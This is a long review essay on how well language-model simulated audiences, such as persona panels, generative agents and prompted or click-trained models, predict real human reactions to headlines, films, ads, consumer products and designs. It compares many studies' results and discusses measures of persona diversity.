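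Adding personas changed almost nothing here. Allowing the agents not to know things helped far more, and making them forget helped somewhat. This is a useful warning for builders of simulated audiences, who usually add personas first. Even the final version follows human learning only loosely, and it would probably do worse with other readers because the researchers tuned it to this group of students.

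The researchers then used the simulated readers to select training data. A model wrote several articles about each of many scientific abstracts, the simulated readers scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned a small model on the articles with positive scores. In a new study, people compared this model's articles with those of an agentic generator, which writes in several steps, and preferred the fine-tuned model's articles in 87% of cases.

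The gain in learning was much smaller. People answered 88.1% of the questions correctly after reading the fine-tuned model's articles and 85.5% after reading the others. Their scores had risen by 45.7 and 44.6 percentage points respectively from what they were beforehand, a difference that chance could easily produce. *KnowledgeGain* relies instead on a normalised gain, which divides the increase by the room for improvement. Someone who goes from 40% to 85% has gained 45 of a possible 60 points, a normalised gain of 0.75. The normalised gain was 0.777 for the fine-tuned model and 0.719 for the other, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

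The simulated readers ranked the two systems correctly, but with normalised gains of only 0.378 and 0.330. They were also poor at predicting which topics people would learn more about. The human study compared the fine-tuned model with a different kind of generator, not with the same small model fine-tuned on unfiltered articles, so some of the 87% may be due to the fine-tuning rather than the filter.

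### Films, books and games

A streaming platform must decide which new films to promote before anyone has watched them. In *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs*, researchers at Comcast asked Meta's Llama models to rank short lists of new releases by future popularity, with a score and reasons for each film. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert helping an editor. The study doesn't simulate viewers, so it is a useful comparison for systems that do. The films came out 6 to 12 months after the models' training data ended, so the data can't have included reviews, though it may have included advance coverage of the productions.

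The outcome was how much viewers on Comcast's platform interacted with each film. As a baseline, the researchers ranked films by how closely their catalogue entries resembled those of 100 films and programmes that were popular just before the release. The table gives the largest Llama model's results relative to that baseline.

| What the model knew about each film | Put the most popular film first | Found the three most popular films |
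|---|---|---|
| Genre | −80% | −17% |
| Synopsis | −25% | +19% |
| Genre, synopsis, content rating, character types, mood and era | −17% | +8% |
| All of these, with cast, crew and awards | +28% | +31% |

These are relative changes, and the researchers don't publish the underlying hit rates. But they report that the baseline picked the most popular film twice as often as a random ordering, so the best Llama model must have picked it about 2.6 times as often as chance.

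Most of the improvement came from adding information about the cast, the crew and their awards. The model may largely be relying on famous names, which is a good way to forecast an audience but doesn't help a screenwriter. A medium-sized Llama model given the same information found the top three films 25% more often than the baseline but put the right film first slightly less often. The first result matters more to an editor who has several places to fill on a page.

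Bougie and Watanabe, of the Toyota subsidiary Woven by Toyota, simulate viewers with agents built from people's viewing histories. The agents browse catalogues of films, books or video games page by page. Language models tend to rate everything highly, so each agent's prompt specifies how picky it should be. The prompt describes the agent as not picky if its human counterpart's ratings average 4.5 stars or more, and as extremely picky if they average below 3.5.

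Besides the record of its own experiences, each agent has a second memory that maps links between real users, items and features such as actors. When the agent considers a film, the program follows these links to similar films and adds their ratings to the prompt. The agent can therefore consider other people's opinions, but those people exist only as records and never respond to it, so this is still a panel. With this memory and some practice at browsing, the agents gave films ratings that differed from the real ones by 0.45 stars on average, compared with 0.71 for an earlier simulator, Agent4Rec.

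The best evidence comes from a business, where Bougie and Watanabe had the results of 55 A/B tests of food recommendations. A/B tests are live experiments that show different users different versions of a service, and these measured success by the number of pages people visited. The agents' behaviour correlated better with the real results than the behaviour of two earlier simulators did. Bougie and Watanabe then used the agents to choose settings for the recommender. Users visited an average of 3.87 pages with those settings, compared with 3.21 with the existing settings and 3.26 with settings chosen by a standard offline measure.

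That is about 21% more pages. Few studies of simulated audiences report a change in a real service, but the data here are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the result. The experiment also tests only the recommender, not the items it recommends. A restaurant service can use it to decide which dishes to show first, and perhaps a record label can use it to decide which of its songs to put at the top of a page, but it doesn't measure whether any of the songs is good.

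### Advertisements and messages

Explore-Generate-Simulate is the most developed of these methods for advertising. Liu and colleagues used it to choose among their thirty phone announcements. Their eight scenarios also include an airline representative facing reporters after a crash, a student writing a dating profile, and a barista talking to a customer.

GPT-4 tailors the simulated audience to the message by writing a separate question for each group. The press group is asked which announcement would earn the phone more coverage, whereas a question about buying it would make more sense for customers. The groups compare messages in pairs because a model that rates them one at a time tends to give similar drafts the same score.

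Human raters preferred the messages chosen this way to ones that GPT-4 wrote directly or after reasoning step by step. Liu and colleagues also report good results on situations that people had described on web forums. The simulated audiences agreed reasonably well with the raters in five of the eight scenarios. Eight scenarios are too few for an advertiser to tell in advance whether its own campaign resembles the five or the other three.

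Part of the success also comes from how the messages are drafted, independent of the simulated audience. GPT-4 first produces several pieces of advice, some deliberately unorthodox, and writes three messages for each combination of them. In four scenarios the unorthodox advice improved the messages, and in five the highest-rated message combined several pieces of advice. A company could use this drafting method and have people choose among the results. The simulated audience still helped, since the messages it picked got higher human ratings than the rest. But the raters were judging how effective a message seemed, without anyone actually trying to sell them a phone.

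### The missing test on a society

A simulated society would add little for some of these purposes. *PREFINE* writes for one person, and what a student learns from an article doesn't depend much on what other students thought of it. A society would add more for films and advertisements, since Comcast's hits presumably owe something to word of mouth and to the editors who promote them, and a company announcing a phone wants customers to talk about it.

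None of these systems can represent that. Building a simulated society for this purpose would be justified by a test that runs a work through interacting agents and compares the outcome with the work's reception among real people, but none of these systems provides one. The rerun of Music Lab comes closest, but its newly generated songs had no real audience, so there were no real hits to compare with the simulated ones.

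Comcast's data would suit such a test well because the films appeared after the models' training data ended and the company knows how popular each became. Researchers could give the same agents the same films twice, once in isolation and once with each agent's reactions visible to the others, and see which run ranked the films' popularity more accurately. They should also compare both runs with the single Llama model, which needs no agents, because a platform has no reason to pay for a simulated society that can't outperform it.

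Outside researchers will find this hard to do because the companies own the records of what people watched and bought. Firms that sell simulations have the same problem unless their clients share such records. Simile is an example, since its founders' interview study does not show how well their agents would judge a film or a song.

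## Do simulated audiences predict what real people click, like or buy?

Companies seldom publish data on what their audiences did, but the news site Upworthy's headline tests are public. The Upworthy Research Archive covers the tests the site's editors ran between January 2013 and April 2015, and lists how many randomly chosen visitors saw each headline and how many clicked. When two headlines ran with the same picture and one drew clearly more clicks, the wording was almost certainly the reason.

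About 1% of the people who saw a typical headline clicked on it, but the wording could make a large difference. In an example from Jung and An, two headlines for the same article had click rates of 1.20% ("She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree") and 0.27% ("Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?").

The archive's creators reported in 2024 that the random assignment of visitors to headlines may have gone wrong between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, so a headline from those months could have won because it was shown to keener visitors. Researchers can leave out those months, but they can't undo the effect of editors watching the results to decide when to end a test. A headline that was ahead when the editor stopped the test may only have been lucky.

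A language model may also have been trained on the winning headlines, since Upworthy published them. Jung and An gave their model the first half of each of 600 headlines, and it completed only one correctly. It recalled winning headlines no better than losing ones. Jung and An didn't run this check on the commercial models they tested.

The simulated people in this section cannot see one another's choices, so all of the evidence is about panels or a single model.

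### Ten personas against one typical reader

Builders of simulated audiences usually assume that a varied panel predicts better than a single generic reader. Alexandre Maiorano tested this on Upworthy headlines in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* He selected 190 sets of headlines in which one headline had beaten each of the others by a statistically clear margin. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rated, from 0 to 1, how likely a reader was to click each headline. Each of the panel's ten personas gave three ratings, and for comparison the model gave thirty as "a typical U.S. social-media news reader in 2014". Maiorano then ranked the headlines by their average rating.

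| Model and reader | Rank correlation with real clicks | Picked the most-clicked headline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, ten personas | 0.082 | 39.1% |
| Gemini, generic reader | 0.336 | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1, ten personas | 0.088 | 42.0% |
| GPT-4.1, generic reader | 0.345 | 61.7% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order matches the real one, 0 means the two are unrelated, and −1 means the predicted order is the reverse of the real one. Picking at random would have found the winner about 30% of the time in a larger selection that included these sets. The panel was therefore somewhat better than guessing at finding the winner, but almost useless for ranking the rest.

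Gemini's generic reader gave the headlines no usable order in 51 sets, typically because it scored them all alike. The table does not show these failures, and the reader's rank correlation excludes those sets. In the 136 sets where both kinds of reader produced an order, the generic reader still led by 0.222.

Some of the 190 sets came from the months when randomisation was faulty. When Maiorano removed them, the generic reader's lead in picking winners was 11.4 percentage points with Gemini and 22.4 with GPT-4.1. Its lead in rank correlation remained with GPT-4.1 but shrank to 0.157 with Gemini, which could be due to chance. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate responses to copy, so he had no reason to hope for this result.

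The study doesn't establish why the personas did worse, but their descriptions suggest one reason. Five of the ten personas are described as wary of clickbait, including a retiree who "avoids headlines that feel like tricks". One of Upworthy's winning headlines, with a click rate of 3.23%, was about a nine-year-old who would ask the head of McDonald's a simple question. A real retiree might well describe herself as wary and still click on that headline, but a model can't tell that from the description alone.

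The panel did better on Reddit, where Maiorano compared the titles people had given to the same image when they reposted it. The panel picked the title with the highest share of upvotes 40.3% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the generic reader. Neither succeeded in ranking the other titles. This is weaker evidence than the Upworthy comparison, because the data came from an earlier collection with different procedures, there is no record of how the 600 sets were selected, and a post's votes also depend on when it appeared. An upvote is also a public mark of approval, so it is closer to a stated preference than a click is. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that personas always make predictions worse.

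### Asking a model and training it

Prompting failed badly in Jung and An's headline comparison, possibly because the model they prompted was weak. It has eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the leading commercial models are far more capable. Jung and An, who both work at a company called Sigmine, therefore tried several alternatives on the same 2,892 pairs.

| Method | Picked the headline with more clicks |
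|---|---|
| Small model, prompted | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompted | 62.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with ten similar pairs and their winners in the prompt | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Very small model (0.6 billion parameters) trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Small model trained on clicks | 86.5% |

The simple classifier turns each headline into an embedding and learns from past tests which kinds of embedding tend to win. It has no persona and writes no reasons, and it did slightly better than Opus 5.5. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus matched the classifier when it reasoned at length and voted five times on each pair. A better prompted model clearly helps, but records of past clicks helped much more. Jung and An cite a similar result for posts on X. In PersuasionBench, a study by Singh and colleagues, a prompted GPT-4o picked the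 post with more likes 60–62% of the time, while a model trained on likes did so 76–81% of the time.

An editor should expect less than 86.5% accuracy in practice, because Jung and An used only the pair of headlines with the clearest difference in clicks from each test. A third of the later tests had no clear pair. When the trained model had to pick the best of all the headlines in a test, usually about four, it was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Maiorano's 61.7% doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is better than the trained model, because he kept only the sets with an undisputed winner, which are easier.

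Accuracy also depended on how the question was asked. For 2,292 of the pairs, Jung and An asked three models which headline they would click and which had the higher click rate. Sonnet 5.5 scored 65.5% when choosing as a reader and 68.0% when predicting the winner. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 51.1% and 61.4%, and an instruction-following version of the small model scored 51.8% and 56.5%. All three were less accurate when choosing as a reader. Together with Maiorano's result, this raises a concern about simulated audiences, which rely on having a model act as a person.

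### The wrong sign on questions

Some of these errors are systematic. In the real clicks, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one. The correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.174 across the test pairs. For the prompted small model's picks it was +0.075, so the model tended to favour headlines with question marks. For Opus 5.5's picks it was −0.072, which is in the right direction but less than half as strong. After the small model was trained on clicks, its correlation was −0.176, almost exactly the real figure.

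The sign matters because careless mistakes would only pull a correlation towards zero. They couldn't turn a penalty into a bonus. An editor can average out careless mistakes by asking many times, but asking the small model a thousand times would only make her more confident that she should add question marks. The two Batman headlines show the error: the prompted small model and Opus both chose the one that ends in a question. (Jung and An used a rule to find a pair in which both models made this mistake, so the example says nothing about how often it happens.)

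Jung and An describe the prompted answers as reflecting stated preferences. The model may have learned what people say they like instead of what they click, but Jung and An didn't survey anyone to check. If asked, real readers might also say they prefer the question, or they might pick the winner. The difference between 53.7% and 86.5% measures how much the model gained from training on clicks, not the gap between what people say and what they do.

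### Likes, news clicks and watch time

A trained model did much better than a prompted one on short videos. Jung and An had both models classify 200 new videos as being in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. Given titles and written descriptions of four still frames, the trained model was right 78% of the time and prompted Sonnet 58%. Given titles alone, they were right 68% and 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The descriptions therefore improved the trained model's accuracy but not Sonnet's.

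Sonnet and the trained model predicted news clicks about equally well once they had the reader's click history. They had to pick which of up to five articles a particular reader had clicked, and a random guess would be right 21.8% of the time. Sonnet scored 28.7% with no information about the reader and 38.1% with the titles of the last ten articles the reader had clicked. The trained model rose from 31.0% to 40.2%. On 3,000 further cases, Sonnet scored 38.6% and the trained model 38.1%. Ten real clicks thus helped a prompted model considerably, and more than Maiorano's descriptions of invented people did. A news site that has its readers' click histories but can't train a model could prompt one instead.

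Neither method predicted watch time well. Each pair had two videos of similar length that the same person had seen on the same day, only one of which had held her attention. Sonnet picked the right one 53.5% of the time without her viewing history and 59.4% with it. The trained model scored 55.9% without the history and 56.1% with it.

These three datasets are less trustworthy than the headline tests. In the news and likes data, a recommender chose what each person saw, so a video may have many likes per view because the platform showed it to people likely to enjoy it. A model trained on these records may partly learn how the recommender matches content to people.

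### What shoppers say they would buy

The most favourable evidence comes from surveys. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, used 57 surveys of 150 to 400 Americans each, with 9,300 respondents in total. Respondents looked at a slide describing an idea for a personal care product and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. For each respondent, the researchers gave a language model the person's age, income and other known facts, showed it the same slide and asked the same question. The researchers work at the consultancy PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products.

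Models are bad at giving such ratings directly. GPT-4o nearly always answered 3, whereas most people answered 4 or 5. The researchers therefore let the model reply in words and converted the reply into a rating. They wrote a reference statement for each point on the scale, from something like "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" to its opposite, and measured how similar the reply's embedding was to that of each statement. The program subtracts the lowest similarity from all five and divides by the total, which gives a probability for each rating:

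probability of rating r = (similarity to r − lowest similarity) ÷ sum of these differences over all five ratings

Suppose a simulated shopper writes that she'd probably buy the toothpaste because it is easy to pack, and her reply's similarities to statements 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.32, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.40. Subtracting the lowest similarity, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing these by their sum, also 0.30, gives ratings 1 to 5 weights of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%, for an average rating of 4.0. The method keeps the ambiguity of "probably", which would be lost in a single number. Maier and colleagues averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

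The researchers then compared each product's average simulated rating with its average real rating. Most of the real averages were within a few tenths of 4.0, so close together that even two groups of people would not have ranked the products identically. To measure how far people agree, the researchers repeatedly split the real respondents into random halves and correlated the two halves' averages. They report the correlation between simulated and real averages as a percentage of the correlation between the halves. If the halves correlated at 0.7, for example, a score of 90% would mean that the simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.63.

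| How GPT-4o gave its rating | Share of the attainable correlation | Similarity to the real spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Picked a number | 80% | 0.26 |
| Wrote a reply, then converted it into a number itself | 85% | 0.72 |
| Wrote a reply, which the program compared with reference statements | 90% | 0.88 |

(A similarity of 1 would mean that the simulated and real ratings had the same distribution.)

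A conventional statistical model that learned from half of the surveys and predicted the other half reached only 65%, so the language model was using more than the product's category and price. The language model's result is strong for a method that needs no training. But the researchers adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and how well the statements would work on new ones is unknown. The researchers also suspect that the method succeeds because people discuss products like toothpaste so often online. If so, it would probably work less well for an unusual first novel.

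Demographic facts helped here, unlike in Maiorano's study. When Maier and colleagues removed them from the prompts for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model's share of the attainable correlation fell from 92% to 50%. Without a persona, the model gave nearly every product a 4 or a 5, but with one it gave lower ratings when the shopper was short of money, as real shoppers did. The studies also differed in design. Each simulated shopper copied the known facts about a real respondent, while Maiorano's ten readers were invented, based loosely on statistics about social media users. His generic reader also already had a role and a date, which made it a stronger baseline than a prompt with no shopper in it.

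The outcome was only what people said they would buy. A simulation that matches a purchase survey perfectly also reproduces any difference between survey answers and actual purchases, and respondents often overstate what they will buy.

### Simulated advertising tests

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) reran 67 of Amazon's past marketing experiments on AI agents. In a typical A/B test of this kind, the company compares clicks on a banner about free shipping with clicks on one about a discount for members. For each experiment, a general-purpose model simulated 1,000 agents, each with the profile of a real customer who had taken part. Every agent saw both versions. The agents' results matched the real ones on which version did better 70% of the time.

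Hut and Masoero don't consider this clear evidence that the agents can predict the results of individual tests. Always predicting that the new version wins would have been right 57% of the time. The agents leaned towards the new version, which would raise their agreement even if they couldn't tell one experiment from another. The real effects were also so small that repeating an experiment on customers would have given the same winner only 69% of the time. The 57% and 69% rates are only 12 percentage points apart, and the standard error of the agents' score is 6 points.

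The agents predicted the sizes of effects less well than their directions, with an average error several times the typical real effect. When Hut and Masoero sorted the outcomes into launch, don't launch and inconclusive, the agents agreed with the real result 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a subset of 16 tests, correcting the agents with data on customers' earlier behaviour removed much of their exaggeration of effects. Simulations can also underestimate effects. Jung and An cite work by Persson and colleagues in which a model's uncorrected answers recovered only 39% of an effect in the Upworthy data. They also cite a review by Graeber and Roth of over 100 simulation studies, which finds that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are far less reliable about its size.

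A second study from 2026, by Benomar and colleagues, also has agents with personas predict the results of past A/B tests. According to Jung and An, the two studies report between 70% and 80% agreement on the direction of the effect. Even 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the new version won and how often a repeat of the test would have agreed with the original result. In Jung and An's headline pairs, every difference was clear, so a repeat would have agreed nearly every time. A score of 70% on those pairs therefore leaves far more room for improvement than the same score at Amazon.

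### Predicting experiments in social science

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* in Nature in 2026. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), summarising what seems to be the 2024 version of this work, reports that GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of experiments, in many cases more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model can't simply have remembered their results.

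The same survey mentions other successes. One group found that models could predict the outcomes of economic field experiments, though they did less well where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved. Another used personas to simulate experiments on the effects of media and reproduced most of the main findings.

These results make it very likely that language models contain some information about how people react, but they are less help to someone choosing between two banners. A model can rank treatments well by separating those with large effects from those with hardly any, and two professional versions of one advertisement probably differ much less. A correct ranking also doesn't show how large each effect will be, which the advertiser needs to know to decide whether switching to the better banner is worth the cost.

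### Products that don't exist yet

People have more trouble judging something they have never used than familiar things like headlines and toothpaste, and so do agents. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) of Adobe Research tested four ideas for AI assistants that help with documents, such as one that turns a report into interactive audio. They interviewed 51 office workers about how they work and built an agent from each interview, using Park and colleagues' design. The people and agents answered the same 15 questions about each idea, and the people answered again three days later.

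People repeated their own earlier rating exactly only 44.6% of the time. The agents matched their own person's rating 30.0% of the time, or 67% as often as people matched themselves. Agents given only basic facts, such as the person's job, matched 25.9% of the time, and agents given no information matched 25.6%. The differences between the three kinds of agent could be chance. In the original version of Park, Zou and colleagues' interview study, agents scored 85% on social attitudes by the same kind of calculation. New products may be harder to predict than attitudes, but Wang and Siu also used a different interview and different rating scales, so it isn't clear which of these explains the lower score.

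The agents did much better as a group. Wang and Siu measured how far, on average, the agents' ratings would have to move along a seven-point scale to have the same distribution as the people's. The distance was 0.23 points for agents given interviews, 0.39 for those given basic facts and 1.06 for those given no information, which nearly always answered 6. The people's own second round was 0.18 points from their first. The agents given interviews did less well on a question about recommending the product, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, where the distance was 0.49 points, compared with 0.21 for the people's second round.

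Models do less well on SimBench, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets on human behaviour and compares models with groups of people. Jung and An report that the best model scored 40.80 out of 100. Approximating one group's answers to one kind of question is evidently easier than doing so across many groups and kinds of question.

Wang and Siu's agents raised the same broad points as the people in their written comments on the audio assistant, saying that it would help during a commute and had to be accurate and secure. But about 30% of the people rejected the idea outright, and only one agent did. One person explained that he works at a computer, so a tool for phones was no use to him. The agents nearly always said they would consider the product if it were improved. Jung and An cite a similar result from Liang Chen, whose simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people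 who hadn't bought. A company that relied on such comments would learn what to improve but would underestimate how many people don't want the product at all.

### Choosing between designs

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 29 real studies in which organisations had asked people to choose between designs, such as app layouts or illustrations. The studies included 78 choices and 2,073 participants. The models received the same images and instructions as the participants, and in most versions a single prompt described the whole audience instead of one person.

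The most popular design in the simulation matched people's favorite in 53% of the choices with GPT-4.1, and in 65% with the newer GPT-5.2. How good these results are depends on how many designs there were to choose from, since random guessing would match 50% of the time with two designs and 25% with four. The simulated votes were also more evenly divided than the real ones, so a design that people clearly preferred might win only narrowly in the simulation.

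Kuric and colleagues' conclusion that a better model makes no difference is too strong. They base it on the improvement not being statistically significant. With only 78 choices, a real gain of 12 percentage points could easily fail to reach significance, and a gain that size would be useful to a designer. The researchers are also connected to UXtweak, whose platform organisations use to run these tests on people, so they have an interest in simulated tests failing. Their warning about the models' reasons doesn't depend on the scores. The models praised the designs too much and justified their choices with generic qualities, whereas people had personal reasons.

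### Why these results can all be true

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Maier and colleagues compared their simulated shoppers with survey answers, while the headline models were tested against real clicks. Language models learn mostly from text, in which people often say what they like but seldom record what they scrolled past, so the models could plausibly do better at predicting survey answers. The studies don't prove this, because toothpaste and headlines differ in many other ways. A researcher could test it by asking readers which of two headlines they would click, then comparing their answers with the model's and with real clicks on the same pair. Jung and An suggest such a survey but point out that it could no longer reach Upworthy's audience of 2013 to 2015.

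A simulation can also be right about a group and wrong about its members. Suppose 100 people hear a song, and 60 like it and 40 don't. A simulated panel with 60 likes and 40 dislikes matches the group exactly. But if those likes are assigned at random, the panel will be right about only 52 people on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). That is good enough for a record label deciding whether to release the song, but not for a program that writes stories for one particular reader. The agents that Wang and Siu built from interviews were useful mainly for group-level decisions like the label's, although four products are too few to show that such agents would rank a long list correctly.

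Even a simulated group that gives realistic ratings overall may not show which of two works is better. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection, and the toothpaste surveys contain an example. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic facts, Gemini's ratings came closer to the real distribution than with any other method, with a similarity of 0.91, but it lost most of its ability to rank the products. It matched the general enthusiasm of American shoppers but gave good and bad products much the same ratings. GPT-4o's direct ratings were mostly 3s, so their distribution was badly wrong, but the occasional 2 or 4 put the products in roughly the right order. A company choosing between products should therefore check whether the simulation ranks them correctly, while one estimating how many people would buy a product should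 check whether the overall level of the ratings is right.

The remaining disagreement is about which baseline a simulation has to beat. On headlines, Opus 5.5 did much better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple classifier. For a publisher with no records of past tests, random guessing is the relevant comparison, and Opus looks worth consulting. A news site with thousands of past tests would do better to train a small model on them. Most publishers also employ an editor, and neither Upworthy study measured how often an editor would have picked the winning headline.

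## Do simulated audiences differ in taste as much as real ones?

Suppose the publisher shows its crime novel to 100 simulated readers and gets back 100 different comments. The readers may still all judge the book the same way, each giving it four stars. Even if the ratings range from one star to five, the panel may be wrong about who likes what, because the one-star ratings may come from agents modelled on people who would love the book.

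Variety in writing is the easiest kind to measure but the least useful for predicting how readers will receive a book, so it matters which kind a study measured. Nearly all the evidence is about panels, apart from some discussions among five agents.

### Measuring persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight language models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics, hobbies and personality. The agents took a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves. The researchers also had answers to the personality test from 2,058 Americans. The study did not test taste in books or songs, but the same measures would work on ratings of 44 songs.

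The researchers treat each set of 44 answers as a point in space, so that people who answer alike lie close together. To measure coverage, they draw a sphere around each real person, just large enough to reach a few of that person's nearest human neighbours, and count the spheres that contain at least one agent. To measure uniformity, they compare the distances between neighbouring agents with the distances from random spots to the nearest agent. The result is about 0.5 when the agents are scattered at random and approaches 1 when they form tight clumps. Complexity is the estimated number of independent directions in which neighbours differ. For example, if everyone who likes jazz also likes poetry and dislikes thrillers, the answers to those three questions vary in only one direction.

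| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to people on all three measures. Qwen3-4B produced at least one agent near each of 80% of the real people, but its agents differed in only half as many directions as the people did. CoSER-Llama-8B's agents answered 84% of the questions with a 3, the middle of the scale. MiniMax-M2-Her would have ranked first on diversity alone because its agents were very varied and evenly scattered, but hardly any of them resembled a real person.

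Increasing the number of agents from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and complexity only a little. The models also behaved differently from task to task. CoSER-Llama-8B, for example, gave the widest range of answers of any model on the moral scenarios. A model whose answers vary enough on personality could therefore still show too little variety on songs.

The models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated them. With Qwen3-32B, agents assigned a high level of a trait and agents assigned a low level scored 13.7 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each group. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between groups of people, which are usually below 0.5, but that comparison is too harsh because the agents were told to be high or low. If real people were sorted into thirds by their scores, the top and bottom thirds would be about 4 standard deviations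 apart by the same measure, assuming a bell curve. But 13.7 is still far too large, and a jazz fan simulated with this much exaggeration would love every jazz record and hate everything else.

In their introductions, 89% of the agents mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class. The researchers take this as a sign that models drop some attributes. This is weak evidence, since real people rarely mention their class when they introduce themselves.

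### Which personas and conversations add variety

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested which features of a simulation make its opinions more varied. Seven models answered 100 open questions from real chatbot users, on subjects such as religion, gender and AI ethics. The models answered as the same 20 people, described at four levels of detail, and also with no persona. Another model extracted each opinion from the written answers, and Yao measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings.

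One sentence giving an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in variety on most models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location lowered variety on three of the seven models. Adding education, income, religion and politics then changed almost nothing, and a 150-word life story helped slightly. In blind comparisons, people judged the occupation-only answers broader in 38% of cases and the answers with demographic facts broader in 29%, a difference that could be chance. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, had almost no effect.

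Adding personas increased the variety of opinions more than lengthening their descriptions did. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups of five, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from the others, compared with about 30% when he split answers from a single condition at random. This is consistent with the result that 1,100 agents cover little more than 50 do, because Yao's groups were much smaller and an open question allows far more different answers than a five-point scale.

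Yao also compared single answers, interviews with two follow-up questions, and group discussions among five agents. Compared with no persona, the full life story increased the number of kinds of opinion by 46% in single answers, 82% in interviews and only 15% in discussions. Agents' views become more alike when they read one another's. About half of the kinds of opinion in the interviews never came up in the discussions, and vice versa, even after Yao allowed for chance. An advertiser who wants a list of possible objections would therefore get a fuller one by running both interviews and discussions.

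The advertiser can't tell from such a list how common each objection is. Yao counts a view the same whether one agent holds it or half of them do, and he has no human answers for comparison, so some of the added variety may be opinions that hardly anyone holds.

### People and models judging the same works

Few studies seem to have directly compared how much people and agents disagree over the same works. In the best example, Kuric and colleagues had models choose between designs that real participants had already compared. They measured how evenly the votes were spread, from 0 when everyone picks the same design to 1 when every design gets the same number of votes.

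| Who voted | Average spread of votes | Same spread with two designs |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 0.86 | about 72 to 28 |
| A separate agent for each participant | 0.28 | about 95 to 5 |
| One prompt describing the whole audience | 0.93 | about 65 to 35 |

(The last column translates the averages into votes and isn't a result from the study.)

The separate agents probably agreed so much because each picked whichever design seemed likelier to appeal. If 100 agents all judge that design A has a 60% chance of pleasing the person they represent, all 100 vote for A, so a mild preference becomes near unanimity. A prompt that asks for a whole audience's votes avoids this but produces slightly too much disagreement. Removing the details of who was in the audience hardly changed those votes, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from the model's general tendency to predict that audiences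 disagree, and little from the people in this one.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model rated the same human-written and model-written stories on 11 qualities. The human raters saw a clear difference between the two groups on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and favoured the model-written stories on both. The model rater saw a difference on all 11 and strongly favoured the model-written stories. On some qualities it gave all of those stories the same score, even though different models had written them. This is sameness across stories rather than across judges, but it is just as much of a problem for the publisher. If both of the novel's openings came from a language model, such a judge might be unable to tell them apart.

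### Who likes what

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether simulated groups disagree where real groups do. They took people's ratings of how much they liked screenshots of websites and grouped the raters by attributes such as age, gender and education. They then picked pairs of groups with very different ratings and had models simulate both groups in each pair. With GPT-4o, the correlation between the real and simulated differences was −0.37, so pairs that disagreed more in reality tended to disagree less in the simulation.

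Because the researchers kept only pairs with large disagreements, there was less variation to predict, and some differences between small groups may have been chance. So even a good simulation might have produced only a weak correlation. But these problems would pull the correlation towards zero, so they don't explain why it is negative.

The results for music are more encouraging. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), Sguerra, Epure and colleagues at the streaming service Deezer had three models describe the musical taste of 64 of the company's employees. Each model wrote four short descriptions per person, based on the 15 songs that best represented the person's listening over one month, three months, six months or a year. Each employee rated their own 12 descriptions and five written about other people, in random order, from 1 to 7. On the whole,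 the employees recognised themselves, and the length of the listening period made little difference.

The descriptions suited some listeners better than others. Specialists, who listen to a narrow range of music, gave higher ratings than generalists, probably because 15 songs represent a narrow taste more fully. Descriptions with a larger share of rap got lower ratings and those with more metal higher ones, even after the researchers allowed for each listener's age, breadth of taste and usual genres. A preference for popular songs had no clear effect on the ratings, which is evidence against the worry that models can describe only mainstream listeners.

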